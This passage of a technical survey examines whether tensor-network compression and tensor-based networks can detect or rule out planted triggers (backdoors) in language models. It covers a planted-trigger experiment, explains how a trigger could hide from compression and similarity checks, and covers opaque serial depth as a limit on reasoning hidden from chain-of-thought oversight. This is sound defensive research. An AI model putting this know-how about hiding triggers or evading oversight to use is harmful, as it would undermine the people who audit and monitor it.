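| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.55 | 79.25 | 77.87 | 76.54 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 79.76 | 78.19 | 77.90 | 76.77 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 19.03 | 19.00 | 18.33 | 18.10 |
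| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.05 | 22.44 | 22.58 | 17.74 |

Tomut and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as 2% to 3%, but the smallest model lost 4.0 percentage points on HellaSwag and 5.3 on GSM8K, nearly a quarter of the original GSM8K score. The reported 93% reduction in memory is relative to a model stored with 32 bits per number. Switching to 16 bits would halve the memory without any tensor network. The version compressed only with 4-bit numbers was smaller than the one compressed only with tensor trains, and it scored higher on four of the five benchmarks.

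The paper does not give the bond dimensions kept, so readers can't calculate how much of each matrix the truncation discarded. It also gives no scores from before the retraining. The text lists three chat datasets as the retraining data, but one caption mentions MMLU data. If the retraining included MMLU questions, the MMLU score would be inflated.

Other methods remove more weights from particular parts of a model. According to *A Practical Tensor-Network Compression Pipeline for Production-Scale Large Language Models* (2026), a method called TensorLLM compressed attention weights by a factor of up to about 250 while improving scores on reasoning benchmarks. The improvement means that the discarded weights had been affecting the answers, so the compressed model computes a different function from the original.

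### Small errors in weights and large errors in outputs

Most of these methods choose the compressed matrix $Z$ to minimise the sum of squared differences between its entries and those of the original matrix $W$. Tarasov and colleagues cite evidence that the compressed model can behave differently from the original even when this sum is small. They also report that a light repair after compression recovered only part of the lost quality.

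A matrix with two rows and two columns shows the reason:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Z=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Replacing $W$ with $Z$ discards only 0.01% of the squared weight. But if the layer's actual inputs all lie along the second coordinate, its output drops to zero.

Some methods therefore minimise the average error on sample inputs $x$ instead:

$$\mathbb E_x\,\lVert(W-Z)\,x\rVert^2 .$$

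This usually preserves ordinary behaviour better, but it gives no weight to directions that the sample never uses. A response to a rare trigger could depend entirely on such directions.

For any input, replacing $W$ with $Z$ changes the layer's output by at most the largest singular value of $W-Z$ times the length of the input vector. This bound covers triggers too, but only for one layer, and later layers can amplify the change. If each later layer can at most double a difference, 31 of them can multiply it by up to about two billion. Retraining usually weakens the bound further, because it moves $Z$ away from the best approximation to $W$.

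### What a successful compression shows

If a truncated model matches the original on a set of tests without retraining, the discarded weights were not needed for those tests. If the model was retrained, it may have relearned abilities that truncation destroyed, so the result shows only that a smaller model can pass the tests, not which weights the original used.

Two networks with similar scores can also give different answers on many inputs. In another MNIST experiment, Hamreras and colleagues compared an ordinary network of 63,050 parameters with one of 19,002 that used tensor decompositions. The networks were trained separately and classified 98.22% and 97.79% of 10,000 test images correctly, making 178 and 221 errors. They could have given different answers on anywhere from 43 to 399 images. Average scores on language model benchmarks have the same limitation, and comparing individual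 answers would be more informative.

A smaller parameter count still leaves enough room for a concealed behaviour. At 16 bits each, 2.1 billion parameters hold 33.6 billion bits, while a trigger of 20 tokens from LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 300 bits to specify.

Ordinary tests don't reveal whether a rare behaviour survives compression. Suppose a weight matrix contains a term $s\,uv^{\mathsf T}$, where $u$ and $v$ have unit length and are orthogonal to the matrix's other singular vectors. Suppose also that $v$ is orthogonal to every activation vector that ordinary text produces, while a trigger produces an activation along $v$. Test scores on ordinary text are then the same with or without the term, whatever the value of $s$. Truncating the matrix by singular value keeps the term if $s$ is above the cutoff and removes it otherwise. A method that minimises the error on ordinary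 text can remove the term without increasing that error, even if $s$ is large.

An analyst who doesn't know the trigger therefore can't tell whether compression has removed it, or whether compression has also removed a rarely used safeguard, such as the refusal of a particular dangerous request.

Multiverse Computing has also compressed DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and the compressed version reportedly lost the original's censorship. Retraining alone can change which questions a model answers, so showing that the truncation caused this change would require comparing the compressed model with a full-size copy retrained on the same data. Testing the truncated model before any retraining would also help. Even if the model no longer refused any of the questions tried, other restricted topics or wordings might still produce refusals.

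The same design would work for planted behaviour. Researchers could train a model to respond to a known trigger, truncate it to several bond dimensions without retraining, and measure both the response to the trigger and ordinary accuracy at each one. If the response regularly disappeared long before ordinary accuracy fell, truncation would be a useful precaution against similar triggers. It would not guarantee protection against a developer who knew about the precaution and gave the trigger's term a large singular value.

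## Experiments with planted behaviour in tensor-based networks

A planted trigger should be easiest to find in a network whose function can be derived from its weights by algebra alone. ReLU and softmax prevent this, so a small group of researchers trains classifiers and transformers that use multiplication instead. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) planted a trigger in one of these networks and detected the change without using any image that contained the trigger. However, they could compare the network with copies saved before the change, which many defenders cannot do.

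### Bilinear layers and bilinear attention

The feed-forward layers of many current language models compute two lists of weighted sums, pass one list through a smooth gating function, and multiply the lists together. A *bilinear layer* leaves out the gate:

$$y=D\bigl((L\tilde x)\odot(R\tilde x)\bigr),\qquad \tilde x=(1,x).$$

The matrices $L$ and $R$ compute the weighted sums, and $D$ mixes the products. The extra 1 in $\tilde x$ lets the layer produce constants and linear terms. Written out, each output is

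$$y_i=\sum_{j,k}A_{ijk}\,\tilde x_j\tilde x_k,\qquad A_{ijk}=\sum_h D_{ih}L_{hj}R_{hk},$$

a polynomial of degree 2 whose coefficients are in the table $A$.

*Bilinear attention* replaces softmax with a second set of queries and keys. The update of token $i$ is

$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i}(q_i\cdot k_j)(q'_i\cdot k'_j)\,v_j .$$

All five vectors are linear in the layer's input, so the output has degree 5. The stripped-down attention in Levine and colleagues' theorem has only one score for each pair of tokens, and its output has degree 3.

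Substituting one polynomial into another gives a polynomial, and the degrees multiply. Three bilinear layers together have degree 8, and two layers of bilinear attention have degree 25. Adding a layer's input to its output, as transformers do, doesn't change these degrees. The full table of coefficients soon becomes too large to write out. For three bilinear layers of width 256, it has $257^8$ entries per output, or about $1.9\times10^{19}$, although the layers can have fewer than 600,000 weights.

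### Low rank in a single layer

For one output of a bilinear layer, the coefficients form a matrix $Q$. Averaging the coefficient of $x_jx_k$ with that of $x_kx_j$ makes this matrix symmetric without changing the output, which then equals

$$x^{\mathsf T}Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $Q$ and the $v_i$ are its eigenvectors, which have unit length and are orthogonal. For example, the product of two inputs has two eigenvalues, $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, because

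$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

An output with $k$ nonzero eigenvalues has a separation rank of at most $k+2$, whatever the order of the inputs. At any cut, the terms that involve only A add up to one function of A, and those that involve only B add up to one function of B. These two functions contribute at most 2 to the separation rank, and the mixed terms contribute at most the rank of $Q$, which is $k$.

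Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that trained layers often come close to this case. In classifiers of handwritten digits, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large enough to matter, and keeping a handful per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The main eigenvectors looked like pen strokes. In a classifier trained without added noise, some eigenvectors also picked out pixels at the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues used the weights alone to design patterns for edge pixels that were active in fewer than 1% of images, and these patterns made the classifier misread digits. This is encouraging for finding rarely used behaviour in weights, although this weakness arose by accident and nobody had tried to hide it.

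The approximation was rougher in language models. Pearce and colleagues trained three transformers with bilinear layers, the largest with 335 million parameters. They chose which outputs to study using sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity as a few active features out of many. Approximations using one eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's true value, and those using two had a correlation above 0.75 for most features. One feature responded to phrases such as "not good", and its two largest eigenvalues were 0.62 and $-0.66$, close to the pattern for a product of two quantities. But a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only about 56% of the variance. The correlations were also measured only on inputs where the feature was active, so they give little information about inputs on which a trigger might unexpectedly activate it.

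Pearce and colleagues suggest that one could prove limits on a layer's outputs by measuring the weights that an explanation leaves out. In the simple case of one bilinear layer, if every omitted eigenvalue has size at most 0.01, dropping them all changes the output by at most $0.01\,|x|^2$ for every input $x$, including any trigger.

### Truncating several layers together

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) extends this analysis to stacks of bilinear layers, called χ-nets. Treating each layer separately can mislead, because a direction with large weights in one layer may hardly affect the next. The paper's algorithm first works upwards from the input, rewriting each layer so that all the scale ends up in the final matrix. It then works back down, measures how much each hidden direction contributes to the whole network's coefficient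 table, and drops the directions that contribute least. If every truncation discards at most a share $\epsilon^2/(2^{L+1}-1)$ of the squared weight, where $L$ is the number of layers, the whole table changes by at most a fraction $\epsilon$.

The results are preliminary and come mainly from one three-layer network, which classifies digits from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, with about 85% accuracy. Removing about 70% of its hidden dimensions did not reduce accuracy. The effective bond dimensions, which count large terms more than small ones, were 2.1, 3.3, 13.3 and 5.7 at its four links. Analysing each layer separately gave values between 83 and 229. The first two layers were almost linear, with about 90% of their weight on terms that multiply an input by a constant.

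The abstract describes χ-nets as equal in accuracy to ordinary networks, but in the paper's own comparison they scored 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points below ReLU networks of the same depth. The small effective bond dimensions are also weak evidence against triggers, because small terms barely change them, just as they barely change entropy. The error bound applies to the coefficient table, and Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work.

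### A similarity measure for whole networks

Two networks that compute the same function should have matching coefficient tables, but their raw tables may differ. One bilinear layer can compute $x_1x_2$ by selecting $x_1$ with $L$ and $x_2$ with $R$, and another can do the reverse. Each table has one nonzero entry, but in a different position, so the cosine between them is 0. Averaging each table over all orders of its input indices puts $\tfrac12$ in both positions, and the cosine becomes 1.

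Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues build this averaging into their measure, *tensor similarity*:

$$\operatorname{sim}(A,B)=\frac{\langle A,B\rangle_M}{\sqrt{\langle A,A\rangle_M\,\langle B,B\rangle_M}} .$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two coefficient tables, and $M$ sets the weight of each pair of coefficients. The similarity lies between $-1$ and 1. With a suitable $M$, it equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other, because each polynomial has exactly one fully symmetric table and the cosine between two tables is 1 only if they are proportional.

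One choice of $M$ makes the inner product equal to an average over random inputs,

$$\langle A,B\rangle_M=\mathbb E_x\bigl[f(x)\cdot g(x)\bigr],$$

where the entries of $x$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Nobody has to draw any inputs, because a theorem by Isserlis expresses the average of a product of such entries as a sum over all ways of pairing them. For two quadratic functions with symmetric matrices $A$ and $B$, the result is

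$$\mathbb E_x\bigl[(x^{\mathsf T}Ax)(x^{\mathsf T}Bx)\bigr]=2\operatorname{tr}(AB)+\operatorname{tr}(A)\operatorname{tr}(B).$$

By this formula $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ have a similarity of $\tfrac13$. They depend on different inputs, but neither is ever negative.

For deep networks, the calculation proceeds layer by layer. A matrix $G$ records the overlap between each hidden value of the first network and each hidden value of the second. It starts as the identity matrix. Let $l_h$ and $r_h$ be the rows of $L$ and $R$ in the first network, and mark those of the second with a prime. The overlap between product $h$ in one network and product $h'$ in the other is

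$$E_{hh'}=(l_hG\,l'^{\mathsf T}_{h'})(r_hG\,r'^{\mathsf T}_{h'})+(l_hG\,r'^{\mathsf T}_{h'})(r_hG\,l'^{\mathsf T}_{h'}),$$

and the matrix for the next layer is $D\,E\,D'^{\mathsf T}$. The diagonal entries of the last matrix sum to the inner product. Each layer takes a few matrix multiplications, so the amount of computation grows with the number of layers and never involves the full table.

The recursion can compare deep networks, even though networks with loops are generally intractable, because it treats every use of an input as a separate copy. It compares the coefficients of the unfolded, tree-shaped networks rather than summing outputs over real inputs. As a result, it can average over the order of indices only within each layer. For example, two-layer networks that compute $(x_1x_2)(x_3x_4)$ and $(x_1x_3)(x_2x_4)$ have identical functions, but the recursion gives them a similarity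 of 0. A similarity of 1 still proves that two deep networks have the same function up to scale, but a low similarity does not prove that their functions differ.

The recursion as printed also leaves out pairings within a single network. For $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, it gives 0, whereas the average over random inputs gives $\tfrac13$. One author describes the recursion as a very tight approximation.

### The street-number experiment

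Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure on an SVHN classifier with one bilinear layer. After ordinary training, they trained it further on data in which 10% of the images had a small black diamond in the upper right corner and the label 9. The network then classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9. Its accuracy on clean images was still 85% on the training set and 81% on the test set, so ordinary accuracy did not reveal the attack.

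They saved copies of the network throughout training and compared every pair. The separation score is the average similarity within the "before" and "after" groups minus the average similarity between them, so a higher score means a clearer split.

| Comparison | Separation score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine between raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all classes | 0.24 |
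| Tensor similarity, class 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity separated the groups better than the other two measures that don't require knowing the trigger. The clearest split without the trigger came from the coefficients for class 9, the attack's target. An analyst who doesn't know the target could check all ten classes.

These scores require copies of the model from before and after the change, and knowledge of where to divide them. A company that fine-tunes its own model, or receives a modified version of a model it already holds, would have an earlier copy. Someone who downloads a finished model with a trigger trained in from the start has nothing to compare it with. Even with an earlier copy, the score shows that something changed but doesn't identify the diamond.

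Legitimate training also changes a network. In another experiment on SVHN, the researchers introduced the digits in stages, removing 9 and later restoring it. The similarity for class 9 separated copies whose current training data included 9 from those whose data did not. A control stage of further training on unchanged data stayed in the same group, which suggests that the measure can ignore some routine training. However, adding a new digit produced a clear split, as planting a trigger did, so a split alone is not a sign of an attack.

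The small network may also have made this trigger unusually easy to detect. Its outputs are quadratic in the pixels, so it cannot respond only to one exact arrangement of many pixels. Learning the diamond changes coefficients that affect every image in which those corner pixels vary. A deeper network can represent a much narrower trigger.

The researchers also applied tensor similarity to a language model, but without a planted trigger. They trained a transformer with two layers of bilinear attention, no feed-forward layers and 2.9 million parameters on about 3.9 billion tokens of text, then compared 101 copies saved during training. Tensor similarity divided the copies into distinct stages, while the other measures mostly separated only the earliest copies from the rest. The researchers didn't investigate what had changed between stages, so the experiment shows that tensor similarity can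 be calculated for a small transformer but doesn't test whether it can find concealed behaviour.

### How much a high similarity rules out

One reason the paper gives for preferring a measure that needs no data is that it can rule out backdoors (planted triggers). This is correct when a trusted network and a suspect one have a similarity of exactly 1, because they then have the same function up to scale, so the suspect has no trigger that the trusted one lacks.

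Just below 1, the guarantee is much weaker. Take the earlier trigger on 20 bits, a function that returns 2 on one string and 1 on all others. With bits written as 1 and $-1$, the trigger is a product of 20 factors of the form $(1\pm x_i)/2$, which five bilinear layers can compute. Each input appears at most once in every term, so the average over normally distributed inputs equals the average over all bit strings. The similarity to the constant function is

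$$\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1+3\varepsilon}}\approx1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2},\qquad\varepsilon=2^{-20},$$

or about 0.9999995. On 40 bits, it differs from 1 by less than $10^{-12}$, which is far below the rounding error of the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning. Almost any legitimate fine-tuning would lower the similarity much more than that. Comparing a network with an incomplete explanation has the same problem. A similarity of 0.99 leaves about 2% of the squared weight unexplained, enough on 20 bits for roughly 20,000 triggers of this kind.

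A similarity close to 1 does limit the difference on every input, but how useful the limit is depends on the degree. If two networks of degree $n$ have similarity $s$, there is a scaling factor $c$ for which

$$|g(x)-c\,f(x)|\;\le\;\sqrt{1-s^2}\;\|B\|\;|\tilde x|^{\,n},$$

where $\|B\|$ is the length of the symmetrised coefficient table of $g$. The difference between the tables has length $\sqrt{1-s^2}\,\|B\|$, and an input multiplies this by at most $|\tilde x|^n$. For 40 inputs of size 1 and a constant, $|\tilde x|^2=41$. With one bilinear layer the factor is 41, so a similarity within $3\times10^{-8}$ of 1 guarantees an error below 1% of $\|B\|$ everywhere. With five layers the factor is about $6\times10^{25}$, and the same guarantee requires a similarity within about $10^{-56}$ of 1. The measure can therefore rule out triggers in shallow networks, but in deep ones it can do so only if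 the match is exact.

### Random strings and real text

In an online discussion of the work, a commenter objected that the measure gives too much weight to inputs nobody uses. For a language model, the commenter argued, most of the dissimilarity between two networks would come from their behaviour on random strings. One of the authors replied that detecting such differences is an advantage, and that an analyst who cares about a particular dataset could choose an $M$ based on the correlations in that dataset.

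The paper's experiment on modular arithmetic supports the commenter's concern. A network learned to add two numbers modulo 113, eventually answering all 12,769 possible inputs correctly. The similarity between successive copies of the network kept changing after that point. Some of this change came from growing confidence in the right answers, since the loss was still falling. But with no errors left on any valid input, the continued change did not indicate concealed behaviour.

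The researchers also tested how well tensor similarity tracks output similarity when inputs are not normally distributed. They trained one-layer networks to find the second-highest of four numbers, drawn from nine distributions. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for eight of the distributions. It fell to 0.61 for the ninth, in which the fourth number was always $-10$, because many of the weights then had no effect on the answer. Text is more like the ninth distribution than the other eight, since most combinations of tokens never occur.

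Basing $M$ on real data would reduce this problem but also remove much of the protection, because directions that don't appear in the data would get no weight, as in compression methods fitted to sample inputs. Giving all strings equal weight doesn't make a one-string trigger visible either, as the 20-bit calculation shows. The objection and the reply both concern broad differences in behaviour, where the choice of inputs matters a great deal.

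### Short explanations and faithful ones

Another approach is to measure the explanation itself. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, treat explaining a network as compressing a description of what it does. If $L$ is the length of a description in bits, $f$ the network's function and $g$ the explanation, then

$$L(f)=L(g)+L(f\mid g).$$

They call the first term on the right complexity. The second term measures faithfulness by the length of the corrections needed to turn the explanation into the network's true behaviour. They then look for the simplest explanation whose error stays within a limit set by the user.

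Requiring an exact description would expose a trigger. If the explanation misses one 40-bit string, the corrections must include about 40 bits to identify it, plus the different output. But the error limit lets an explanation omit such corrections. The limit applies to each component of the network, which is stricter than comparing only final outputs, and the user chooses how to measure error. If the user counts only errors on typical inputs, omitting a rare trigger adds no measured error. Errors in individual components can also grow as they pass through later layers.

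Gauderis and colleagues prove that the shortest explanation is no longer than a description of the network's parts, their connections and the method for interpreting them. This bounds the explanation's complexity, $L(g)$, but not the residual, which is subject only to the chosen error limit. For example, "the network always returns 1" is a very short explanation of the trigger function, but it leaves out the only behaviour of interest. A safety guarantee would therefore need a measure of error that covers every input. For one bilinear layer, the largest omitted eigenvalue provides such a measure.

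### Starting from an ordinary network

All these methods need a tensor-based network, but most models in use are not tensor-based. *Tensorization of neural networks for improved privacy and interpretability* (Pareja Monturiol, Pozas-Kerstjens and Pérez-García, 2025) builds a tensor train for an ordinary network without looking at its weights. The method uses a set of samples, usually training data. For each position in the chain, it queries the network on every input that combines the earlier values from one sample, any value at that position, and the later values from another sample. A singular value decomposition of the results determines the bond dimension, and solving linear equations gives the small tables. With 100 samples of 40 bits, this takes at most about 760,000 queries, out of 1.1 trillion possible inputs.

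The train is exact if the function has small ranks and the samples capture all the different rows and columns at each cut. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues don't prove that their samples do this, and they note that the method does not explore all possible inputs. They choose training data because it shows where the network's behaviour matters in ordinary use. For a random 40-bit trigger, the queries have at most about a one in 1.4 million chance of including it. If the queries miss the trigger, the train will describe a network without one.

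Combining samples makes the method somewhat better than testing on the samples themselves. If a trigger needs one phrase early in the input and another later, and each occurs in a different sample, some of the queries may join them, so the method can find a combination that the training data never contained. Both phrases must still appear somewhere in the samples.

Another option is to convert the network by retraining. Pearce and colleagues did this with TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing the gates from its feed-forward layers over 120 million tokens and then training on another 280 million. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that received the same extra training but kept its gates. The attention layers still used softmax, so the converted model was only partly tensor-based. Retraining may also remove a trigger or create new behaviour,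 so finding no planted behaviour in the converted model would not show that the original had none.

A third option is to leave the model unchanged and describe its activations with polynomials. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) does this for the language model Qwen 3.5. The activations come from sample texts, so the description also depends on which texts are chosen.

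### Performance and the difficulty of interpretation

If tensor-based transformers worked as well as ordinary ones, developers could build them from the start. Bilinear feed-forward layers perform almost as well as standard ones. In small language models trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues measured a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, a standard gated design, after training on the same amount of data. SwiGLU needed about 6% less data to reach the same loss. With equal training time, the difference almost disappeared.

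Replacing softmax attention is a larger change. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on web text, one for each combination of standard or bilinear feed-forward layers with softmax or bilinear attention. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more batches of data to reach the same loss as the standard design. Bilinear attention accounted for nearly all of the difference, even though it gave the model about 10% more parameters.

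Riggs estimates that the true difference lies between 15% worse and 10% better. The comparison assumes both kinds of attention run equally fast per step, but softmax attention ran much faster in practice because its code was specially optimised. For very long texts, bilinear attention can need less computation, because its sums can be rearranged to avoid comparing every pair of tokens. With heads of width 128, this advantage begins at around 16,000 tokens. The rearrangement works because the rank of the attention matrix is at most the square of the head width. This limit on rank also makes bilinear attention less expressive than softmax.

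In earlier runs at about the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), the tensor-based versions did much worse. Riggs suspects that the training settings, which others had tuned for softmax at that size, caused this. The 500-million-parameter models also normalised their queries and keys, a step that is not polynomial, so they were not completely tensor-based. No one yet knows how the designs compare at the size of today's leading models.

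Tensor-based networks would be hard to understand even if they performed well. Riggs has been trying to reverse engineer a language task and some simple algorithms in them, and still finds it very hard despite the algebraic tools. Decompositions can reduce the number of hidden directions in each layer, but the remaining directions are often densely connected to those in the next layer, which makes it hard to explain later features in terms of earlier ones. Riggs cannot yet interpret a tensor-based transformer the size of GPT-2 small and so doesn't present such models as a safe alternative, but recommends them to other researchers as an easier case on which to test their methods first.

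## Other bounds on unexplained computation

Several limits on hidden computation apply to ordinary transformers without removing softmax or gated units. They concern how many steps a model can take between readable outputs, how many bits its weights can store, how many features a layer can compute at once, and the gap between an explanation and the model's performance.

### Steps between readable tokens

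Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, their chain of thought, before they answer. A transformer produces each token in one forward pass through a fixed number of layers, so a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, where an overseer can read it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) at Google DeepMind made this argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

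*Opaque serial depth* is the greatest depth of a model's computation between one interpretable point and the next. The depth of a circuit of simple gates is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. A function's depth is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes it and has a size at most polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. The size limit rules out a giant table of answers. In an ordinary language model the tokens are the interpretable points, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of a single forward pass.

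Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably infeasible, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding them, or apply a piecewise smooth function to one number. Adding $n$ numbers in pairs takes $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ levels. A layer of ReLU units with four inputs each therefore takes four levels: one to multiply by the weights, two to add and one for the ReLU. For a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output, the total is $2+4+3=9$ levels.

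Brown-Cohen and colleagues did this calculation by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models and wrote a program that does it from a model's code.

| Model | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The program takes seconds instead of hours, but its bounds are about 28% higher because it misses shortcuts such as folding an added constant into a sum. Both columns are calculated for the longest text each model accepts.

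Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks and uses only a few for each token. The model had 91 billion parameters, of which 11 billion were active for any one token, and the program gave a depth of 4,096. They conclude that such models are likely to be shallower than dense ones of similar active size. This is plausible, because blocks placed side by side add parameters without lengthening any path. But the model also differs from Gemma 3 12B, the dense model used for comparison, in other ways, including having 28 layers rather than 48. Its figure is also for texts of only 512 tokens, though by the hand formula the same length would lower Gemma's bound only slightly, from 8,754 to 8,626.

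Other designs can have far greater opaque depth. If a model feeds its hidden state back into itself for 1,000 steps without writing tokens, its opaque depth is 1,000 times that of one pass. If it can keep activations in a permanent memory and process them again later, its opaque depth has no fixed limit.

These figures depend on which points count as interpretable, and DeepMind's definition leaves that choice to the user. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, propose a rule that a company can apply before training (*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, 2026). Under their rule, a model's output tokens count as interpretable if they got their meaning from pretraining on human-understandable material, later training has added no new kinds of output, and nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a code for some other type of data.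 Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change the result, even if it makes the chain of thought illegible, so a low depth under this rule doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the text.

Redwood's gates are also more powerful than DeepMind's, so the two depth bounds are not comparable. Each gate can be any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit can have up to $10^{26}$ gates. Because several operations fit into one gate, the bound for Gemma 3 1B drops to 1,954, less than half of DeepMind's figure for the same model.

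Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with both a readable chain of thought and a depth above 17,000. They estimate that depth would grow by about 22% a year if current trends in training continued. Part of the depth of one outlier, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, comes from a repeated normalisation that handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters. Without it, the longest path would be 25% shorter. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition of depth, which counts steps regardless of how much computation each one performs.

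Depth and separation rank limit different things. The equality function on two 20-bit strings has a separation rank of over a million, but a circuit of depth 6 can compute it. The first level compares all 20 pairs of bits, and the other five combine the results. A single Redwood gate is enough if each string is packed into one 32-bit value.

Conversely, suppose a network puts the inputs in A through a cryptographic hash function a million times and returns the last bit. The output doesn't depend on B, so the rank is 1, but nobody knows a way to compute it in far fewer consecutive steps. If no such way exists, a network with a depth below 17,000 can't do this calculation in a single forward pass, whatever its weights. Recognising a 40-bit trigger, by contrast, needs only six levels. Sheffield and colleagues hope that depth limits will also constrain more worrying tasks, such as planning a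 takeover, but nobody has worked out the least depth such tasks need.

### Bits stored in the weights

A model with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each can't store more than $Pb$ bits. We can calculate this limit without an experiment, but trained models seem to store much less.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured storage by training small transformers on random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried $64\times11=704$ bits with no pattern to learn. If a sequence can be encoded in 200 bits using a trained model's predictions, the model must have stored the other 504. The total stored rose with the number of sequences until it plateaued. The plateau averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and only slightly more, 3.83, with 32-bit numbers. These figures are lower bounds on capacity because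 training may not find the best weights, but an analyst who wants to rule something out needs an upper bound.

Measurements on facts gave a lower figure of about 2 bits per parameter. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people and calculated the fewest bits that could explain how accurately the models recalled them. Models reached 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. Rounding the weights to 8 bits made no difference, while rounding them to 4 bits lowered the figure to 0.7. In one test with seven junk tokens for every useful one, storage of the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Experiments with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter, so estimates vary nearly fivefold with the task and setup. *Incompressible Knowledge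 Probes* (2026) nevertheless estimates how many parameters closed models have from how many facts they can recall.

*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports that increasing depth by running the same block of layers four or eight times instead of once didn't change the number of bits stored.

For a model with 8 billion parameters in 16-bit format, the proved limit is 128 billion bits and the estimate from random text is about 28 billion. Even if an analyst added up everything the model is known to store, an uncertainty of just 0.1 bits per parameter could leave 800 million bits unaccounted for, enough for over two million 20-token triggers at about 300 bits each.

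LoRA updates, known as adapters, are a more promising case because they are small. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the random-text method to them and found that they store 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. The smallest adapter, with about 12,000 parameters, stored about 29,000 bits, which would still hold nearly a hundred such triggers. But its number format uses 16 bits per parameter, so the adapter takes up 24 kilobytes and can't enable its base model to reproduce every possible 100-kilobyte file of random data.

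An adapter's training method can further limit what it stores. Tan and colleagues planted secrets in the answers of some training examples. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the answers directly, stored 92% of the bits in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards the model's own attempts, stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a secret. Earlier work argues that a right-or-wrong reward supplies at most about one bit per attempt. An analyst with a complete training log could use this to bound how much information a training run added, though 300 attempts would already allow for about 300 bits.

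### Features in superposition

Interpretability researchers often describe a network's activity in terms of features, such as "this text mentions a bridge". Networks seem to use many more features than they have neurons, by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. This is called superposition, and it works if only a few features are active at once. A layer of $n$ neurons can represent exponentially many features, but computing new features takes more resources.

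*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that must compute the AND of every pair among $m$ features. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and responds when at least two of them are active. Averaging all the neurons connected to both features in a pair gives an estimate of their AND. Other active features sometimes set off these neurons too, but the average stays close to the right answer when few features are active.

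For inputs in superposition, the theorem requires $\sqrt m$ neurons, up to logarithmic factors, while the abstract gives a weaker bound of $m^{2/3}$. Hänni and colleagues also sketch how a deep network of width $d$ could imitate sparse logical circuits of width about $d^{1.5}$.

The logarithmic factors can be enormous. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of the result for inputs outside superposition, which contains a factor of $\log^8 m$, or about 25 billion for a million features. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give sharper figures for a related problem. They store $m$ features as random directions in one vector, with $k$ active at a time, and calculate how wide the vector must be for simple threshold units to read every pairwise AND from it. For a million features with 20 active, their leading-order formulas give widths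 between about 3,200 and 5,400, depending on the error standard and the choice of thresholds. A vector of GPT-3's width is therefore wide enough for all 500 billion pairs, although each AND still needs its own unit to read it out.

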